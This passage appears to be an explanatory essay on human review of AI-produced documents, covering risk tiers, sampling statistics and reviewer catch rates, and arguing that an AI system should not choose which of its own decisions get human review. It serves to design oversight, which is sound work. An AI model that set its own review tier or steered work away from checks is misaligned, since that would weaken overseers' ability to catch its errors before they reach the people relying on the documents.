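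Risk tiers fail when a high-risk document looks routine. A two-line email that confirms a deadline may matter more than a 40-page report, and the tax client's question about two dates would probably have seemed simple. In the example, each high-risk document placed in the unreviewed group adds about ten hours of expected loss. Sorting documents by what they could cause, such as a payment, a medical decision or a legal commitment, is therefore safer than sorting them by length or type. The sender shouldn't make the final decision about the tier, because choosing the low one saves the sender time.

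The AI shouldn't decide which of its decisions need human review. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps itself but waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. This is useful, but a model that misunderstands a document may also misjudge which of its decisions are consequential.

Sampling gives individual readers little protection. If reviewers check 10 percent of documents and find 60 percent of the errors in them, they have only a 6 percent chance of finding any particular error before release.

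A sample is mainly useful for measuring how often errors occur, but a small one gives less reassurance than it seems to. If a perfect reviewer checks 30 randomly chosen documents and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If the reviewer catches only 60 percent of errors, the rate could be about 16 percent. To rule out a rate above 1 percent, a perfect reviewer would have to check about 300 documents and find no errors, and a reviewer who catches 60 percent would have to check about 500.

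Sampling works best on the low-risk documents that nobody else reviews. In the example, checking 30 of these a month would take 15 hours and could reveal a rise in errors, as well as documents that belong in the high-risk group. The reviewers should draw a new random sample each month and check extra documents whenever the organisation changes its model, its prompts or the kind of work it delegates. If they find a contract among the party notes, they should search the rest of the low-risk group for others, because more have probably been misfiled for the same reason.
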